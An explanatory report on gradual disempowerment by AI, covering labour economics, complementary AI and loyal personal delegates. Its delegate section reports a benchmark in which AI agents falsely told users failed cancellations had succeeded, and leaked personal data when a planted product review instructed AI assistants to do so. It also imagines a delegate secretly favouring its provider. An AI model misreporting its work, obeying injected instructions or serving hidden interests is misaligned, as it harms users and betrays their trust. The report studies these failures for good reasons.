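# Technologies that strengthen collective human agency against disempowerment by AI

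## What is human influence, and how could technology protect it?

Human influence over institutions is people's ability to change what governments, companies and other large organisations do. It is a kind of agency, the ability of a person or group to form aims, act on them and change what happens. People exercise agency over their own lives when they choose a job or a place to live. Collective influence is the power of people in general over the economy, the state and culture. A person can live quite freely in a country whose public has very little collective influence. Some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to erode this influence, and propose to protect it with technology, much of it built on AI.

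*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which first circulated in January 2025 and appeared at a leading machine-learning conference that July, gave the problem its usual name, gradual disempowerment. The term means the step-by-step loss of collective human influence as AI replaces people in roles that institutions once needed them for. Older accounts of AI catastrophe mostly involved a system that conceals its aims and seizes power, but gradual disempowerment could happen while every system does what its operator asks. By October 2026 the idea had reached a general audience through pieces such as CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

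80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, an introduction for people choosing a career, sketches how people could lose influence to AI. A financial firm deploys AI traders that outperform human ones, and a politician wins an election with AI advisers. Both see this as success rather than a loss of power, and their rivals copy them. Some years later, a company board tries to overrule its AI's strategy, and the share price falls because the AI's strategy was better. Officials find that they no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. People notice only then that the systems have been pursuing measures of success that differ a little from what is good for people.

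### Being needed, and having formal control

Institutions serve people imperfectly, but well enough that over the long run populations have grown richer and lived longer. Kulveit and colleagues trace this to two sources. The first is formal control, which people exercise by voting, choosing what to buy and going to court. The second is that institutions have needed people to function, and an organisation that needs people has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, whatever its leaders think of them.

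A company that needs workers has to offer terms they will accept. A ruler who wants to break up a demonstration needs police or soldiers, who may refuse the order. Culture has also needed people to make it and to be its audience, so ideas that left their followers poor or dead tended to disappear with them. AI could reduce the need for people in each case by doing the work, carrying out the order or producing the culture.

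Taxes are another tie between states and wage earners. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the European Union, where most governments tax labour more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, automation raises value added by 12 percent, but public deficits still grow because income moves from wages to capital. Further automation of the public sector adds to the fiscal pressure in all but two member states. The model leaves out job losses, which would increase deficits further. It does not show that a state that collects less from wages will care less about wage earners. A government could raise taxes on capital, but it would then depend on the owners of capital for its revenue, which is roughly what Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

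What economists call the resource curse is a partial precedent. Countries that depend on oil or minerals tend to develop worse institutions, and a common explanation is that a government whose income doesn't come from taxes has little need to bargain with its people. The pattern has exceptions, and although oil revenue can replace taxpayers, it has never also replaced a country's soldiers and clerks.

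Anthropic has tried to reproduce the soldier's refusal in its AI model, Claude. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, quotes the constitution that the company wrote for Claude, under which the model should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "just as a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". If this works, the check on power survives, but it would depend on a text that a single company writes and can revise, rather than on thousands of separate people, each of whom a commander had to persuade.

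Elections and courts continue even when people's work is no longer needed, but the control they give people has probably always depended on that need. A government that ignores a vote risks strikes, unpaid taxes and an unreliable army, and these risks are much smaller once it has automated its workforce and army. Kulveit and colleagues add that losses in one domain feed losses in another. Those who hold economic power can shape both laws and public opinion, and changed opinions alter what people buy and how they vote. For this reason, they describe the eventual loss as effectively irreversible.

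### Two objections

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that human labour may lose its value but argues that this would not make humanity as a whole lose power. Some people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. It is also hard to see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies would lose control while truthful AI advisers are warning them about it. The notes conclude that a world in which well-aligned AI leaves everybody powerless is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose aims differ from those its makers intended).

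This objection is strong against the claim that all of humanity would lose influence, but weak against the claim that the public would. If a few thousand owners and officials stay in charge, everyone else has still lost collective influence. The notes give the same explanation for this loss: states lose their incentive to look after citizens whose work has no economic value. The objection does change what a remedy must do. Helping humans keep pace with machines would not be enough, because people would also need leverage over other people, meaning the ability to change a decision against the wishes of those who hold power.

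*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, so their society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička predicts that the mere expectation of advanced AI will set off movements, counter-movements and perhaps major conflict, and thinks these could halt or reverse the trend. History supports this view, since people have rarely accepted large losses quietly. But much past opposition succeeded because somebody needed the people who took part. A strike hurts an employer because the work stops. If AI does the work, an angry public still has a motive to resist but has lost one of its main means of doing so, which raises the question of what could replace it.

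### A better assistant for everyone

Giving people AI of their own may not be enough to protect their collective influence. Suppose everyone receives a loyal and capable assistant that finds benefits they had missed, contests mistaken fines and explains planning applications in plain words. The government also acquires AI, on a larger budget. It replaces clerks, tax inspectors, police officers and eventually soldiers, and draws more and more of its revenue from companies that own data centres. Each person can now deal with the government more ably than before, but the public has lost power over the state because no public employees are left who could stop a policy by refusing to carry it out, and falling wages barely reduce government revenue.

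Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, makes this point more generally. If people hold, say, 60 percent of the agency in the world, and companies and states hold 20 percent each, then giving every person an AI representative also leaves companies and states with more agency, unless they go without AI themselves. They can pay for more powerful systems, and may find it easier to make those systems act together than people with different aims would. Kulveit still wants people to have representatives, which help "at the margin", but thinks they also need something like a state whose institutions exist to empower its citizens.

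Most people encounter AI as a helpful product. The essay *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* warns that anyone who pictures future AI as a better chatbot, which ordinary people use to work and learn, will overlook a shift in the balance of power between citizens and their rulers.

Other researchers draw similar distinctions between the personal and the collective. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, looks at individual users whose conversations leave them with distorted beliefs or value judgements that are not authentically their own. It treats the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as a "more permanent, structural, and pervasive" form of disempowerment. The two forms may be connected, since teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone while the teams' output drifts away from human values. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports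 Bales's distinction between incapacitation, in which AI undermines people's power to get things worth having, and disenfranchisement, in which AI plays the key role in deciding humanity's future. The citizens with their excellent assistants have escaped incapacitation but could still be on their way to disenfranchisement.

### Four kinds of response, and a warning

Kulveit and colleagues group possible responses under four aims: measuring influence, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and aligning whole systems.

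Measuring human influence means tracking how much of the economy, culture and politics people still steer, and agreeing in advance on what would count as a warning sign. Researchers have proposed formal measures of agency for this purpose, though a measure of one person's options may not reflect the public's power well. Aligning whole systems is the least developed aim. It requires research into how a society of people, institutions and AI systems could as a whole stay true to human values, even when each AI system already serves its operator faithfully.

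Limits on AI include rules that require human oversight of important decisions, progressive taxes on revenue from AI, and social norms in favour of human agency. Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits as stopgaps. Reserving a decision for a person means giving up whatever AI would have added, a loss that grows as AI improves. Companies and countries that keep the rule fall behind those that drop it, so the pressure to weaken it grows too. Limits can delay disempowerment, but a society that relies on them alone has to accept this growing loss indefinitely and persuade its competitors to do the same.

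Strengthening human influence is the aim that leads most directly to technology. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more robust democratic processes, which could keep up with decisions made at machine speed. They want AI systems that people can understand, so that citizens can still deal with the law or a public office without having to trust everything a machine tells them. They propose AI delegates that search, negotiate, speak or decide for someone. These delegates would represent that person's interests faithfully while remaining competitive with the AI that is replacing people. They also recommend tools for forecasting and collective bargaining, which could help people foresee a bad outcome and agree on how to avoid it. None of these proposals is a worked-out plan, and 80,000 Hours, which thinks the problem may be very important, says it is unclear which interventions are best.

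The paper also warns that a remedy can shift the burden from one system to another. If AI displaces most workers, the state could replace their wages with a regular payment. This would protect people economically, and may well be the right thing to do. But workers can bargain with an employer, leave for another one or go on strike, while people who live on a state payment depend on a single payer and can do little except vote if the payment shrinks. Their protection would then depend entirely on politics, just when the state needs them less as taxpayers and employees. The fiscal results for Europe suggest that the displacement of workers could also leave the state with less money for the payments.

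Technical remedies can shift burdens in the same way. A person who uses an AI delegate to escape a manipulative shopping platform now depends on whoever built and runs the delegate. It helps to ask whom people would depend on after adopting any of these tools, and what they could do if that party let them down.

### Five families of technology

The proposals fall into five groups. Some try to ensure that people are still needed, and others try to make formal control effective even if people are needed less.

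- Complementary AI raises the value of what people contribute, so that employers and institutions go on needing them; substitutive AI lowers that value by doing the same thing instead.
- Personal AI delegates make formal control effective by using the rights and choices that their principals (the people they act for) already have on paper but lack the time or expertise to use.
- Tools for bargaining and deliberation help large groups to find common ground and to make and keep agreements, so that people can use their votes, purchases and contracts together.
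- AI-equipped watchdogs, among them regulators, auditors, courts, journalists and campaign groups, make law and public scrutiny effective against organisations that act faster than human staff could check.
- Human augmentation changes human brains or bodies, or links them to machines, to raise human ability, so that people stay useful beside advanced AI.

Keeping people needed preserves influence that nobody has to organise or defend, but developers may not build AI that does this. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) points out that researchers mostly test how well AI does a task in place of a person, and that such tests steer developers towards replacing people. If AI comes to do everything better and more cheaply without human help, tools that complement people will have only delayed their replacement. Whether any of these tools can keep ahead of that replacement is disputed.

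Delegates, bargaining tools and watchdogs could still work in a world that no longer needs human labour, but only if courts enforce contracts, governments accept election results, and companies obey regulators' orders. Better tools for using formal rights could help if law, habit or divisions among the powerful sustain these practices, but will achieve little if institutions followed them only because they needed people.

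## When does AI make people more valuable, and when does it replace them?

The same AI system can complement people's work, making it more valuable to employers, or substitute for it, making it less valuable. Much depends on which parts of a job the system takes over, what it leaves to people, and how much more of the product buyers want once the price falls.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a set of tasks, each done by either labour or capital (here, machines and software). Automation moves tasks from people to capital, so firms need fewer people for the same output. This is the displacement effect. Automation also makes production cheaper, so buyers may purchase more and firms may need more people for the tasks machines cannot do. Either effect can be larger. But Acemoglu and Restrepo show that automation always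 reduces labour's share of the value an industry produces, even where it raises wages.

Technology can also make workers more valuable by creating new tasks. Fibre-optic cable and sensor-controlled heating, for example, gave electricians new work and new expertise to sell. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) cites an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940. New tasks are the main reason two centuries of automation have not driven labour's share of income towards zero.

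But new tasks don't always appear fast enough to replace the work lost to automation. In American manufacturing, labour's share of value added fell from 74 percent in 1981 to 46 percent in 2016. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of American employment in the three decades before their paper to faster displacement of workers, fewer new tasks and weak productivity growth.

### An example with ten tasks

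Suppose a building inspection report takes ten tasks of one hour each. A hundred inspectors work ten-hour days, so each finishes one report a day and earns 200 dollars for it. If there are no other costs, a report sells for 200 dollars.

AI then takes over nine of the tasks, at a cost of 20 dollars per report. An inspector now spends one hour on each report and finishes ten a day instead of one. At the old daily pay, that hour costs 20 dollars, so competition pushes the price of a report down to 40 dollars, a fifth of the old price.

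The number of inspectors who keep their jobs depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If the elasticity is 1, buyers spend the same total after the price changes, so they buy five times as many reports when the price falls to a fifth.

| Elasticity of demand | Reports sold per day | Inspectors needed at the old pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 224 | 22 |
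| 1 | 500 | 50 |
| 1.43 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 250 |

Employment holds steady only if the price elasticity of demand is about 1.43. If the AI were free, an elasticity of 1 would be enough, but here half the price of each report pays for the AI, so demand has to grow more as the price falls to keep everyone employed.

Pay also depends on the elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is 2 and training an inspector takes years, the existing hundred inspectors can supply only 1,000 reports a day. Buyers will pay about 63 dollars for each report, which leaves 43 dollars after the cost of the AI. Each inspector then earns about 430 dollars a day, so AI has more than doubled their pay by doing nine tenths of their job. If the elasticity is 0.5, most inspectors have to look for other work, and those who remain earn what their former colleagues would accept to replace them.

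The high pay also depends on the tenth task being hard to learn. Ride-hailing apps took over the hardest part of a taxi driver's job to learn, knowing the routes, and left the driving, which most adults can do. The number of American drivers grew, but Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that drivers' average earnings fell from 67 percent of the economy-wide average in 2000 to 55 percent in 2018.

### Bottlenecks

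Counting tasks leaves out the quality of the work. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described production in which one failed step ruins the whole product. He named the model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The review *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes David Autor, who applies the model to automation and argues that when machines make some steps more reliable, the steps people still do become more valuable.

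If a person does each of the ten tasks correctly 95 percent of the time, about 60 percent of reports are free of errors. If the inspector then raises the reliability of one task to 99 percent, the share of error-free reports grows by 2.5 percentage points. But if AI does the other nine tasks at 99 percent reliability, the same improvement adds 3.7 points, because fewer reports have errors in those tasks.

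*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) builds on this with a model in which workers have a fixed amount of time. They spend whatever time AI frees up on their remaining tasks, which they then do better. Labour income can therefore rise when AI automates only some of their tasks. The model also implies that the usual indices of exposure to AI, which add up the risk to each task separately, overstate displacement wherever tasks depend on one another.

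The inspector's tenth task may still be automated even if people do it better than AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps that AI can carry out in unbroken chains. A firm may give AI a step that a person would do better, because a person in the middle would break the chain. Consistent with the model, existing patterns of automation show that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. A human task at the end of a process, such as a final check, may therefore last longer than an equally difficult one in the middle.

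Eventually software may do the tenth task too, say for 5 dollars a report. Employers will then pay a person no more than 5 dollars for that hour of work, so an inspector can earn at most 50 dollars a day, however many reports buyers want. If the software's cost falls to 1 dollar a report, the most an inspector can earn falls to 10 dollars a day. Growing demand for reports previously raised demand for inspectors, but employers can now meet it with more software, so an inspector's wage depends on what the software costs.

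### The case for steering AI towards complements

If the tasks that AI takes over matter this much, people might influence which ones developers choose. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that AI researchers have pursued the wrong goal since 1950, when Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. A machine that imitates people well is a substitute for them. The trap is that workers it can replace lose economic bargaining power and then political influence, which leaves them without the means to change course.

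Brynjolfsson also thinks that building AI to imitate people wastes much of its potential. Unlimited free clay pots and horse-drawn carts would not have made an ancient kingdom rich by modern standards, because most of the value created since then came from goods that did not yet exist. Automating one task also doesn't automate a whole job. *The Turing Trap* gives the example of a radiologist, who has twenty-six tasks besides reading scans, including comforting patients and coordinating care with other doctors. Some of these tasks look more open to automation than they did in 2022, since coordination consists largely of messages and records, which language models handle well.

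Acemoglu and colleagues want policy to favour what they call pro-worker AI, which makes human expertise more valuable by extending what workers can do. Making workers faster is not enough by this standard, because the extra output may lower the price of what they make. Letting novices do experts' work helps the novices at the experts' expense. Only technology that creates new tasks is unambiguously pro-worker. Three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics illustrate the differences. The first guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair and destroys the value of a mechanic's training. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, but it also exposes experienced mechanics to more competition from juniors. The third trains mechanics to service spacecraft, a field with almost no incumbents to displace.

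Some existing tools come close to the ideal. A Chinese delivery platform gave couriers with impaired hearing a chatbot that turns speech into text and back, so they could phone customers. The chatbot closed the gap in customer ratings between them and other couriers, and they went on to outperform their colleagues. But a tool's design does not determine how an employer will use it. An assistant that prompts cleaners with disabilities through their work orders is technically similar to the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss its delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues admit they cannot predict which use will prevail.

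They think the market supplies too little pro-worker AI, partly because workers whose knowledge is essential to a profitable product can demand a share of the profit. This gives managers a reason to make those workers replaceable, even if total output falls. The leading AI companies have also built their businesses on selling automation, and their highest goal is to build machines that outdo people at everything.

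The paper proposes nine policies, of which public purchasing may be the most powerful. American governments pay for 43 percent of health spending and 92 percent of school spending, so they could ask for tools that support nurses and teachers. As a precedent, Congress tied payments and penalties to the use of electronic health records in 2009, and the share of hospitals using them rose from about a tenth to nearly all within a decade. Lawmakers could also even out the tax code, which burdens firms more for hiring people than for buying software. The other policies include research grants, antitrust enforcement, a voice for workers in how employers introduce AI, and legal rights for people whose recorded expertise trains their replacement.

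Researchers can also change benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, without legislation. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks jointly. To limit the cost, *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* proposes cheap tests of AI alone for every model, simulated human partners while developers refine a design, and trials with real people before release. It would also score what people learn from the work and how much control they keep. There is some reason to think these evaluations would change what developers build. The paper cites a 2021 finding by Bansal and colleagues that making a model more accurate on its own can make a human-AI team perform worse, because people find it harder to tell when the model is wrong.

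A team of people and AI can score well even if the AI does everything, so a more informative measure is how far the team outperforms AI alone. *CentaurEval* (2025), a programming benchmark, is designed to ensure this gap. It includes only tasks that current models fail at alone, and adds tedious parts that make working without AI inefficient. Such a benchmark can reward good collaboration, but it needs new tasks whenever models learn to solve the old ones.

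Gans, co-author of the bottleneck model, doubts that anyone knows what pro-worker AI is, though he too wants technology that spreads income more evenly. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, takes up this critique and adds that technology's effects on jobs depend on millions of business decisions that no planner can foresee. The mechanics' tools are good evidence for the critics' view, because the same product can help one group of workers and hurt another, and its effect can change with how it is used. An official who had to certify products as pro-worker would often get it wrong. Taxing labour and software equally, or giving workers a say in how their employer uses AI, does not require anyone to make that judgement in advance.

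### How long complementarity can last

Steering AI towards uses that make people more valuable assumes that such uses will exist. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be better at collaborating than at automating because it is unreliable. A tool must be nearly flawless to replace an expert, but it can be wrong quite often and still be useful as an adviser. They think AI that matches people at everything is a long way off. But human workers lose some of this advantage whenever AI becomes more reliable, and economists have modelled what happens when none of it is left.

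*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all the tasks people can. In the model, tasks differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them, and automation advances from the simplest to the most complex. The tasks complement one another, so early automation raises wages, much as it did for the inspectors.

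AI stops making people more valuable and starts replacing them before automation is complete. Let K be the capacity of all machines and L that of all workers, each measured by the amount of task work they can do. Labour is scarce, and earns more than a machine would for the same work, only while the automated share of tasks is below K / (K + L). If machines have nine times the capacity of people, the threshold is 90 percent. Above the threshold, the tasks that only people can do no longer occupy everyone, so some people have to compete with machines, which pulls all wages down to what a machine would earn for the same work. Investment in more machines raises K and therefore the threshold, so wages depend on how fast investment raises the threshold relative to how fast automation spreads to more tasks.

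Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In one, some tasks always remain too complex for machines, and wages rise indefinitely along with output. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) puts that growth at about 2 percent a year. In two others, machines can do every task after twenty years or after five. Output then grows up to ten times as fast, but wages collapse before automation is complete. In the last, wages collapse after a burst of automation, perhaps of office work, but recover once investment catches up, because a long tail of difficult tasks remains.

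New tasks may not help workers in scenarios with full automation. Korinek and Suh argue that new occupations recombine small mental operations that people already performed. Writing prompts for AI was a new job, but it consisted of defining a goal, drafting, reading the result and judging it. An AI system that can do each of these could do the new job as soon as the job appears.

Restrepo (2025) examines the long run in *We Won't be Missed*, assuming that AGI exists and computing power grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Energy, logistics and science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it. Some supplementary work stays with people because automating it isn't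 worth the computation.

The inspectors' wage ceiling then applies to everyone. A worker competing with AI earns A × C, where C is the amount of computation needed to replace that worker at the task hardest to automate, and A is what one unit of computation adds to output. People in supplementary work earn less than this, since otherwise firms would automate their work. If better algorithms drive automation, pay can stay high until AI can do a worker's last remaining task and then drop suddenly, whereas pay adjusts gradually if computing power is the constraint.

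In Restrepo's model, wages do not fall to zero, because computation always has some other use. He shows that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. Otherwise, workers could produce more by separating from the AI economy and working as they did before. This argument fails if they would have to compete with the AI economy for land or energy, although Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of both. The result also applies only to total wages, so wages in any particular profession could still fall.

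Labour's share of income still tends to zero as computing power grows, but this could take a while. Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at about 1,000 human brains, using the higher estimate of a brain's computing power, or 100,000 using the lower one. On those figures, capacity would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion brains, though nobody knows how much computation it takes to replace a worker.

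### Evidence from teams and from payrolls

Experiments on people working with AI fit the idea that whether AI complements people depends on what they can still add. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatoq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually beat people alone but on average did worse than the better of the two partners. Compared with that better partner, it did better on tasks where people outperformed the AI and worse where the AI outperformed people, presumably because people overruled correct answers or accepted wrong ones. Teams also did better at creating content than at making decisions. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so most of them tested systems far weaker than today's, and their average is weak evidence about current models. The pattern of gains and losses is more troubling, because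 AI now outperforms people at more and more tasks.

How a team divides work between people and AI also matters. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* reports a study by Chen and Chan in which language models that commented on people's drafts brought non-experts closer to expert quality, while models that wrote the drafts made experts' work worse because the experts stayed too close to the model's draft. In another study, by Woelfle and colleagues, people and AI appraising medical evidence together were 89 to 96 percent accurate, better than either alone. Good design can therefore make a team worthwhile, at least while each side catches errors that the other misses.

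Outside the laboratory, AI assists people about as often as it does tasks for them. According to the same paper, the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies how people use Claude, counted 52 percent of tasks as augmenting people in its 2026 data, up from 47 percent in 2025. This is mildly encouraging, but the index covers only Claude, which also does the classifying, and it gives more weight to a user who asks for advice on ten emails than to a firm that automates a whole department with a single system.

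Payroll records come closer to showing whom employers still need. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP, and grouped occupations into five levels of exposure, based on how many of their tasks language models could affect. It found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent overall and by 4 percent in the most exposed group.

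Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed groups is now 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them, and base pay barely changed. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

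Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the Anthropic index to separate occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell where delegation was common, by about ten percentage points for each standard deviation of automated use. Where collaborative use was common, employment was slightly higher among workers over 40. This is probably because AI replaces textbook knowledge and complements what people learn from years of practice. If that is right, employers are cutting back on the jobs that train people for senior work. In the inspection reports example, juniors used to do many of the nine tasks, and doing them was how they learned to do the tenth, which seniors handled.

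The figures do not prove that AI caused the pattern. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation roughly halves the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 to 9 percentage points, though education may be the channel through which AI acts. The pattern is also weaker in national surveys. However, SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found reduced hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain. AI is a plausible cause of at least part of the gap, mainly because the decline is larger where AI is used to automate work and smaller among older workers, which neither interest rates nor remote work would explain.

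### Pay and bargaining power

When AI makes workers more productive, they gain leverage only if their employer would lose more when they stop working. So the hundred inspectors have the most leverage when AI does nine of their ten tasks and demand is elastic, because a strike would then stop 1,000 reports a day instead of 100. But they have to act together. If only one walks out, the firm loses ten reports a day, and only until it finds a replacement.

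The inspectors' bargaining power also gives employers a reason to automate the task they still do. The human hour costs 43 dollars per report, so software that does this last task for 5 dollars would save 380 dollars per inspector each day. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms target automation at tasks in which workers earn more than they could elsewhere. Inspectors who rely on the software may also lose some of the skill that made them hard to replace. Complementary AI is therefore best seen as giving workers leverage for an uncertain period. Any higher pay they spend during that period is gone when it ends, but they could use the leverage to obtain things that last longer, such as company shares, board seats or a legal right to be consulted.

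In the long run Restrepo describes, this period is over, even though average wages are higher than today. If half of all workers stopped working now, the economy would collapse, but "in the AGI world, we would not be missed". People would have an income but could not withhold anything the economy needs, unless they owned a share of the computing power or could vote themselves one.

Work that adds little to growth, which Restrepo calls supplementary, can still carry power. He includes judicial work in this category. Korinek and Suh find that wages could keep rising if a society reserved enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest. Wages depend on how many jobs are reserved, because the aim is to keep labour scarce, but collective influence depends more on which jobs they are. Reserving a million hotel jobs would support wages without giving anyone a say over the state, whereas a few thousand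 human judges can stop an official's order. The judges' position would depend on the law that reserves their jobs for people, and a government that no longer needed them for anything else could try to repeal it.

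## Can a personal AI delegate be loyal to the person it serves?

Personal AI delegates could help people use the rights they still have as customers, tenants, patients and voters when the economy no longer needs their work. But if a delegate also works for a retailer or the company that built it, every task people hand over gives that company some control over their lives.

### Where loyalty can fail

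*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tests how faithfully AI agents serve a user when the platform they deal with has its own interests. In each of 192 situations, an agent has to complete a task such as booking a flight or ordering a laptop. It gets the user's request, a dated log of past preferences and twelve personal details, such as a passport number. It has standing instructions to choose the cheapest option that meets the user's requirements, to buy no unrequested extras, and to ask before sharing two particular details. Computer programs simulate both the platform and the user.

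Each situation runs once as a control and nine more times, each with a single change, such as a sponsored listing, so that Liu can trace differences in behaviour to their cause. The agent succeeds only if it makes the right purchase, shares no unnecessary or unapproved details, stays within its authority and reports honestly. Liu counts unnecessary questions separately. An agent that asks about every step could be perfectly faithful but save its user little effort.

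Liu released the benchmark in July 2026 and later rebuilt it from scratch, replacing all the results. In the new version, 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, succeeded in between 2 and 82 percent of bookings. A simple rule-based program succeeded every time without asking any unnecessary questions. The more faithful models also tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions, so users may not have to put up with more of them to get a loyal delegate. Liu did not test the leading commercial models, and the tested models ran with little or no reasoning before each step. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the best delegates available today, but the failures are still informative.

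A delegate first has to learn what its principal wants, perhaps from a short interview and a record of past purchases. The interview may show that someone likes cheap flights, but not whether they would spend five hours in an airport to save ten dollars. The delegate then has to ask or guess, and a wrong guess is hard to spot because it looks like an ordinary booking. When the log in Liu's test recorded that the user was undecided and wanted the agent to ask, agents asked in only 46 percent of cases. Outdated preferences caused less trouble. An old entry that contradicted the current one raised violations only from 19 to 21 percent, which could be chance. But the log dated every entry and always included the new preference, whereas people often change their minds without recording it.

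The delegate's mandate never covers every detail. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains how the law handles this for human agents. If you tell an agent to send a document by overnight mail, the agent has implied authority to choose the courier. If you set a limit of $100 and the agent spends $150, the agent may have to pay the difference. In Liu's test, the most common breach was skipping a required question. In 22 percent of control runs, agents submitted a detail that the user had wanted to approve first.

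Platforms and sellers can also get a delegate to disclose details unnecessarily. When Liu added two "recommended" but unnecessary fields to a form, the share of runs in which the agent gave away unneeded details rose from 2.4 to 58 percent. When a product page included a review with instructions for AI assistants to put two personal details in the order notes, the seller received at least one of them in 41 percent of runs, compared with 0.7 percent without the review.

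Paid placement had little effect. When the platform labelled a more expensive product as sponsored and moved it to the top, its share of purchases rose only from 11 to 12 percent. But Liu's user had asked for the cheapest suitable option, which leaves much less room for persuasion than a request for a nice hotel. Liu notes that in CAVEAT, another test with sponsored placement and similar incentives, agents made the optimal purchase far less often.

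Liu's test does not cover disloyalty by the delegate's own provider, which may be the hardest kind to detect. A provider can give a delegate instructions that users never see, or train it to favour certain sellers. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than 500 dollars. The delegate finds it at 425 and at 450 dollars. It pays 450 because its provider has a deal with that seller, and the user sees a purchase within budget.

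The delegate's report on what it did may be false. Liu separately tested cancellations where the platform added obstacles such as a discount offer and an exit survey. In 184 of the 440 runs where agents failed to cancel, they told the user they had succeeded, so the user would have gone on paying. A true report can also mislead, as when "Bought for 450 dollars, 50 below your limit" leaves out a cheaper offer.

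Users can correct a delegate, which works best when they foresee the problem. When users ruled out offers in advance, no agent accepted a discount or a pause instead of cancelling. Without that instruction, agents accepted such offers in 168 of 1,343 runs, and all 168 involved the same four models. Corrections halfway through a task are harder to judge. Agents succeeded ten percentage points more often when users added a requirement, but only because the new requirement left a single suitable option.

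More general remedies helped less. Liu gave two models a checklist of everything the test required and, in a separate trial, a filter that hid reviews, promotional labels and optional fields. Neither raised success by more than nine points, and the better one closed only 15 percent of the gap to the rule-based program. Users can improve an unreliable delegate a little, but they depend mostly on whoever built it.

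### Platform agents and agent advocates

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) classifies delegates by who controls them. A platform agent belongs to a company that mediates between users and sellers, publishers or other users, and it serves that company's interests. An agent advocate answers only to its user, and could run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. Many agents will fall in between. Kapoor and colleagues expect the first successful ones to be platform agents, because platform companies already have the customers and the data, and need to recover the billions they have invested in AI.

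A platform agent could have more power over people than a website does. Targeted advertising relies on statistical patterns and usually fails with any given person, whereas an agent that has handled someone's mail and shopping for years has detailed information about that person. Customers who suspect a shopping site of hiding better offers can look elsewhere, but if they have delegated the search, they may never see the alternatives. Leaving is also harder, because a new agent would have to learn about the user from scratch. An agent advocate could instead compare offers across sites, block tracking and combine messages from rival services in one place.

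Kapoor and colleagues make three demands to help advocates succeed. One is public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms do not own. A small company can build an advocate on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, but its users then depend on a supplier that may change its strategy. Kapoor and colleagues want democracies to develop public AI alongside private industry and expand the supply of open models.

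They also demand open standards. Credentials would identify who answers for an agent, and shared protocols would let agents from different makers deal with one another. Clearing houses would protect transactions against fraud and collusion. Finally, they demand market regulation that would stop platforms from shutting out rival agents and let users take their data elsewhere.

As Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, companies that build advocates have commercial incentives too, and may turn their product into a platform agent once enough people rely on it. Open models and portable data would make it easier to leave such a company, but users would have to notice the change first, and might still stay for convenience. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots from platform companies even though alternatives exist.

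### A legal duty of loyalty

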